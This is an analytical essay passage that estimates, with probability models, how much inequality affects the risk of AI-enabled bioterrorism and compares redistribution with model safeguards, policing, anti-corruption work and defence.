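The formula assumes that attacks are independent, which may be wrong. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) notes that terrorism tends to come in waves, and that media coverage of one attack may inspire others. If successful attacks always came in pairs, a λ of 2 would mean one expected pair, and P would be 63% instead of 86.5%. Preventing the first attack in a pair would then also prevent the second.

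### Why an equal country stays exposed

A country can reduce only its own contribution to λ, but an infectious disease can reach it from anywhere. Suppose λ is 0.02 and one country contributes 1% of it. If that country became so fair and peaceful that nobody there ever attempted such an attack, its risk from a worldwide epidemic would fall from 1.98% to 1.96%.

How much a country gains from having fewer offenders therefore depends on how many of the crimes against its residents come from within the country. Suppose a country has 1,000 stabbings and 1,000 frauds a year, and its own residents commit 980 of the stabbings but only 100 of the frauds. Halving the number of resident offenders would prevent 490 stabbings and 50 frauds.

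A country's contribution to λ also depends on its population. If every society produced attackers at the same rate per person, Denmark would account for less than 0.1% of λ and India about 17%. A small fall in India's rate would do more for Denmark's safety than anything Denmark could do about its own rate. But governments answer to their own voters, so they are unlikely to redistribute income for the sake of slightly fewer attacks on the whole world.

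### Small shifts in the average

The figures so far suggest that inequality would have to change behaviour a great deal to matter much. The best counterargument is that a small shift in the average person can greatly change the number of extreme people.

Suppose the disposition to harm others follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and worse social conditions raise the average by 0.1 standard deviations. Nobody would notice this change in daily life. The table shows how it would change the number of people beyond various thresholds.

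| Threshold, in standard deviations above the old average | People per million before | People per million after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 28,717 | 26% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,866 | 38% |
| 4 | 32 | 48 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 67% |

The increase is larger at higher thresholds because the curve falls more steeply there. If the shift happened worldwide and only people beyond four standard deviations would attempt a catastrophic attack, a λ of 0.02 would rise to about 0.03, and P from 1.98% to almost 3%. Reasoning like this could justify Zettler's view that small national differences in callousness matter.

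The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used similar reasoning about disease. He and his colleagues compared 52 places in 32 countries and found that the average level of a risk factor for heart disease strongly predicted how many people had extreme levels (Penman and Johnson, 2006, *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*). In 1985, Rose had argued for reducing risk across the whole population instead of treating only the people at highest risk. He thought the two approaches were compatible, according to *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders*. Reducing inequality to prevent misuse would be a population-wide approach, while watching known extremists targets the people at highest risk.

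The argument fails if extreme offenders are not simply the far end of the ordinary distribution. Someone who wants to kill millions because of a delusion may have a condition that income gaps don't affect. Suppose 10 of the world's 40 potential attackers come from the far end of the distribution and 30 have unrelated reasons. Increasing the first group by half would raise the total from 40 to 45, or 12.5%.

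The shape of the curve also matters. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal distribution near the middle but has more people at the extremes. Under a logistic distribution, the same shift would increase the number of people beyond four standard deviations by only 20%. Penman and Johnson doubt that Rose's approach suits obesity because the whole curve has changed shape instead of just moving. A change in spread can matter more than a change in the average. If a normal distribution keeps the same average but its standard deviation grows by 5%, the number of people beyond the old four-standard-deviation mark more than doubles.

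We can't tell from questionnaires which curve is right. If scores on the Dark Factor of Personality were normally distributed, only about 57 of the 1.8 million people in Zettler and colleagues' main sample would be more than four standard deviations above the average. A few dozen people who gave extreme answers as a joke could distort that count. The arithmetic shows that a small effect of inequality on the average could be dangerous, but there is no good evidence that it is.

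### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) argues that some technologies could make even a very small number of destructive people intolerable. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know that in advance.

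Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need international cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

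Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to this group, which is over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each had the means and a 1% chance of success, λ would be 80. Halving their number would lower λ to 40, but a catastrophe would still be virtually certain.

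Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future invention would be, and therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be one or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Cutting the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 saves civilisation only if the number required falls between those two figures. That range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude. If the possibilities span four orders of magnitude, the reduction is 0.3/4, or about 7.5%.

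Redistribution would probably shrink the residual by less than half. The motives Bostrom lists include ideological hatred, revenge for perceived injustice, extortion, delusions and curiosity about what would happen. Less inequality might reduce revenge and perhaps extortion, but it has no obvious effect on delusions or curiosity. If perceived injustice accounted for a quarter of the residual and redistribution halved that quarter, the residual would shrink by an eighth.

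Bostrom does see a use for changing or screening people's motives while a technology is still difficult to use. If only specialists in certain laboratories could use it, checking the people who apply to work there could reduce the risk for a few years. These checks would cover a much smaller group than a whole society and would assess individuals instead of the national income distribution.

### Cheaper skill and the ordinary offender

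Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the people most able to cause a catastrophe are currently among the least likely to want one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that someone who could release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the biologist's ability.

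If he is right, inequality could matter more than it did for past mass-casualty attackers, many of whom were unusually educated or well placed. Righetti's threat model makes it possible to estimate how much more. It covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, and it draws on case studies, comparisons with other kinds of violence, and expert interviews. The table gives his central estimates for 2025 and for a hypothetical future in which AI coaches people through the laboratory work and planning, without further safeguards.

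| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus, before → after | Would try in a given year, per million, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti puts the yearly probability of an epidemic at 0.15% before and about 1% after, allowing for attackers who would fail for practical reasons or be caught, and for viruses that would not spread. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

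AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Multiplying Righetti's figures shows that biologists with doctorates make up about two-thirds of the expected capable attackers before AI supplies the skill, but only about a fifth afterwards. Suppose inequality increases the motive by 30% among everyone except those biologists. This raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 0.165% before AI, and from 1.05% to about 1.3% afterwards. The same effect on motive therefore adds more than 15 times as many percentage points once AI supplies the skill.

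However, most of the newly capable attackers in this example have science degrees. The model includes only people with the resources to make an attempt. They are fewer than 3% of the world's population, and presumably very few of them are poor. A Gini coefficient is a weak indicator of this group's grievances, just as it was for unemployed engineers.

Motive is also the part of the model with the weakest evidence. Righetti's range for each of the two graduate groups spans a factor of 100. For the biologists, it runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. An effect of 30% would be too small to detect within that range. The ideologies he considers most likely to inspire such an attack include doomsday cults, violent environmentalism and anti-natalism, the belief that having children is wrong. None of them is mainly about income. Motives can also change faster than inequality. Righetti cites figures showing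 that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. An infectious disease could kill the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. The work could also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and one person with the wrong motive would be enough.

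Forecasters also expect risk to rise more slowly than skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines forecasts about a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. After they saw the actual trial's results, most slightly lowered their risk forecasts.

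If the necessary skill became easier to acquire, inequality would matter more, but only up to a point. A 30% cut in λ lowers P by 0.6 percentage points when λ is 0.02. The reduction is largest, at 13 points, when λ is about 1.2, and falls below 0.1 points when λ is 10. So if a technology became as easy to misuse as in Bostrom's scenario, reducing the number of people with a motive would again make almost no difference.

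### If AI widens inequality

AI may increase inequality as well as skill. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. According to the philosopher Adam Bales, automation could widen income gaps by replacing low-paid workers while making highly paid ones more productive, or by shifting income from workers to the owners of capital, who are mostly rich already.

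Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that inequality caused by AI could worsen other harms from AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. He draws on the historian Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a public that feels left out. This conflict weakens the state, which is then less able to stop misuse. Rich people may also do little to prevent misuse, because they can pay for private hospitals and live in gated communities. In this account, inequality increases misuse both by weakening protection and by creating motives.

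Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, warn that AI could set off the loop in which inequality and weak democracy reinforce each other. Suppose AI raises a country's Gini coefficient by 2 points on the 100-point scale, and each point leads to political changes that add another 0.3 points. The total increase is:

2 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3² + … = 2 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 2.9 points

The loop makes the first increase about 40% larger. If each point of increase in inequality led to another full point or more, inequality would keep growing until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured how much each point adds in the case of AI, so it is unclear whether the loop is a minor addition or a serious danger.

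Bales presents his scenario as plausible enough to study, not as a forecast, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. For example, AI could make governments better at collecting taxes and catching offenders. And if AI mainly replaces well-paid professionals, inequality as measured by the Gini could fall while the number of frustrated graduates with technical skills grows.

AI could also make inequality look more dangerous than it is. If AI both widens income gaps and makes attacks easier, inequality and misuse will rise together even if neither affects the other. A within-country comparison wouldn't remove this confounder, so researchers would have to compare countries where AI spread equally fast but incomes diverged by different amounts.

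### Redistribution and its alternatives

Governments can reduce misuse in several other ways, each of which affects a different step between a person's motive and harm to victims. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Policy | Speed | Reach | Certainty of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Months for cash payments, decades for effects on children | Mostly harm that starts in the country itself | Fair for theft by desperate people, low for rare attacks |
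| Model safeguards | Weeks or months | Everyone who uses a protected model, in any country | Good against beginners, poor where people can use open-weight models |
| Policing | Months or years | Offenders the police can reach, and others only if foreign governments cooperate | Better against groups than against lone attackers |
| Anti-corruption work | Usually years | Victims anywhere of gangs that officials protect | Fair for scam compounds, low for lone attackers |
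| Defence, such as vaccines and secure software | Months for software, often years for medicine and buildings | Everyone who adopts it, whatever the source of the attack | Fair for cyberattacks, less certain for disease |

The case for model safeguards is that a company can change its model for users in every country at once, without knowing who has a motive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to predict the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if leading models also had closed weights and protection against users who try to trick them, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to check their customers and orders. Reducing the risk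 this much through motives alone would require about two-thirds fewer willing attackers.

These are opinions about a hypothetical situation, and the same experts had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. Safeguards also depend on companies that compete with each other. Amodei writes that the filters Anthropic uses against biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors will leave them out to save money. He therefore favours laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, followed by narrower rules on biological weapons.

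Policing is useful because attackers make mistakes. Righetti cites studies in which between a fifth and a quarter of lone attackers revealed specific plans beforehand, and another in which three-quarters revealed something. Hendrix and Young also found fewer terrorist attacks where administration was better. The threat of punishment does not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, however, so police would have to intervene before the attack. As an extreme case, Bostrom imagines a state in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads sound and video for computers to check. He sets aside most of the drawbacks, but they are severe. A government with that power could crush any opposition, and its abuses could give people new reasons for violence.

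The case for anti-corruption work is strongest where crime depends on official protection, as scam compounds do. Honest officials who closed a compound would protect people in dozens of countries, though neighbouring countries would have to act together to stop the gangs from moving. Hong Kong's example shows that governments can reduce corruption without reducing inequality first. But someone working alone does not need to bribe anyone, so anti-corruption work would do little to prevent the rarest and worst attacks.

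Defence has the advantage of working against any attacker, whether poor, rich, foreign or employed by a government. Amodei recommends early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and faster vaccine development, which would also help against natural diseases. He warns that biology favours the attacker, because a virus spreads by itself while a government has to organise tests and vaccinations for millions of people. He is more hopeful about software, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and fix flaws.

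Of these policies, redistribution is the slowest and least certain way to prevent a catastrophe, but it helps the families who receive the money even if it prevents no crime. It may also reduce more common harms, including theft and possibly domestic terrorism. Krieger and Meierrieks found less domestic terrorism where governments redistributed more. For governments that expect AI to widen income gaps, Bell and Korinek suggest removing tax incentives to automate work, giving workers more power, and eventually sharing out the wealth AI creates.

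Redistribution could also insure against the failure of other policies, because it doesn't depend on which tool an attacker uses. Suppose it reduced the number of willing attackers by 30% worldwide, which is optimistic. If the safeguards in the expert survey worked, it would lower the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.4% to 0.28%. If they failed, perhaps because people could download an equally capable open-weight model, redistribution would lower the risk from 1.25% to about 0.88%, a reduction about three times as large.
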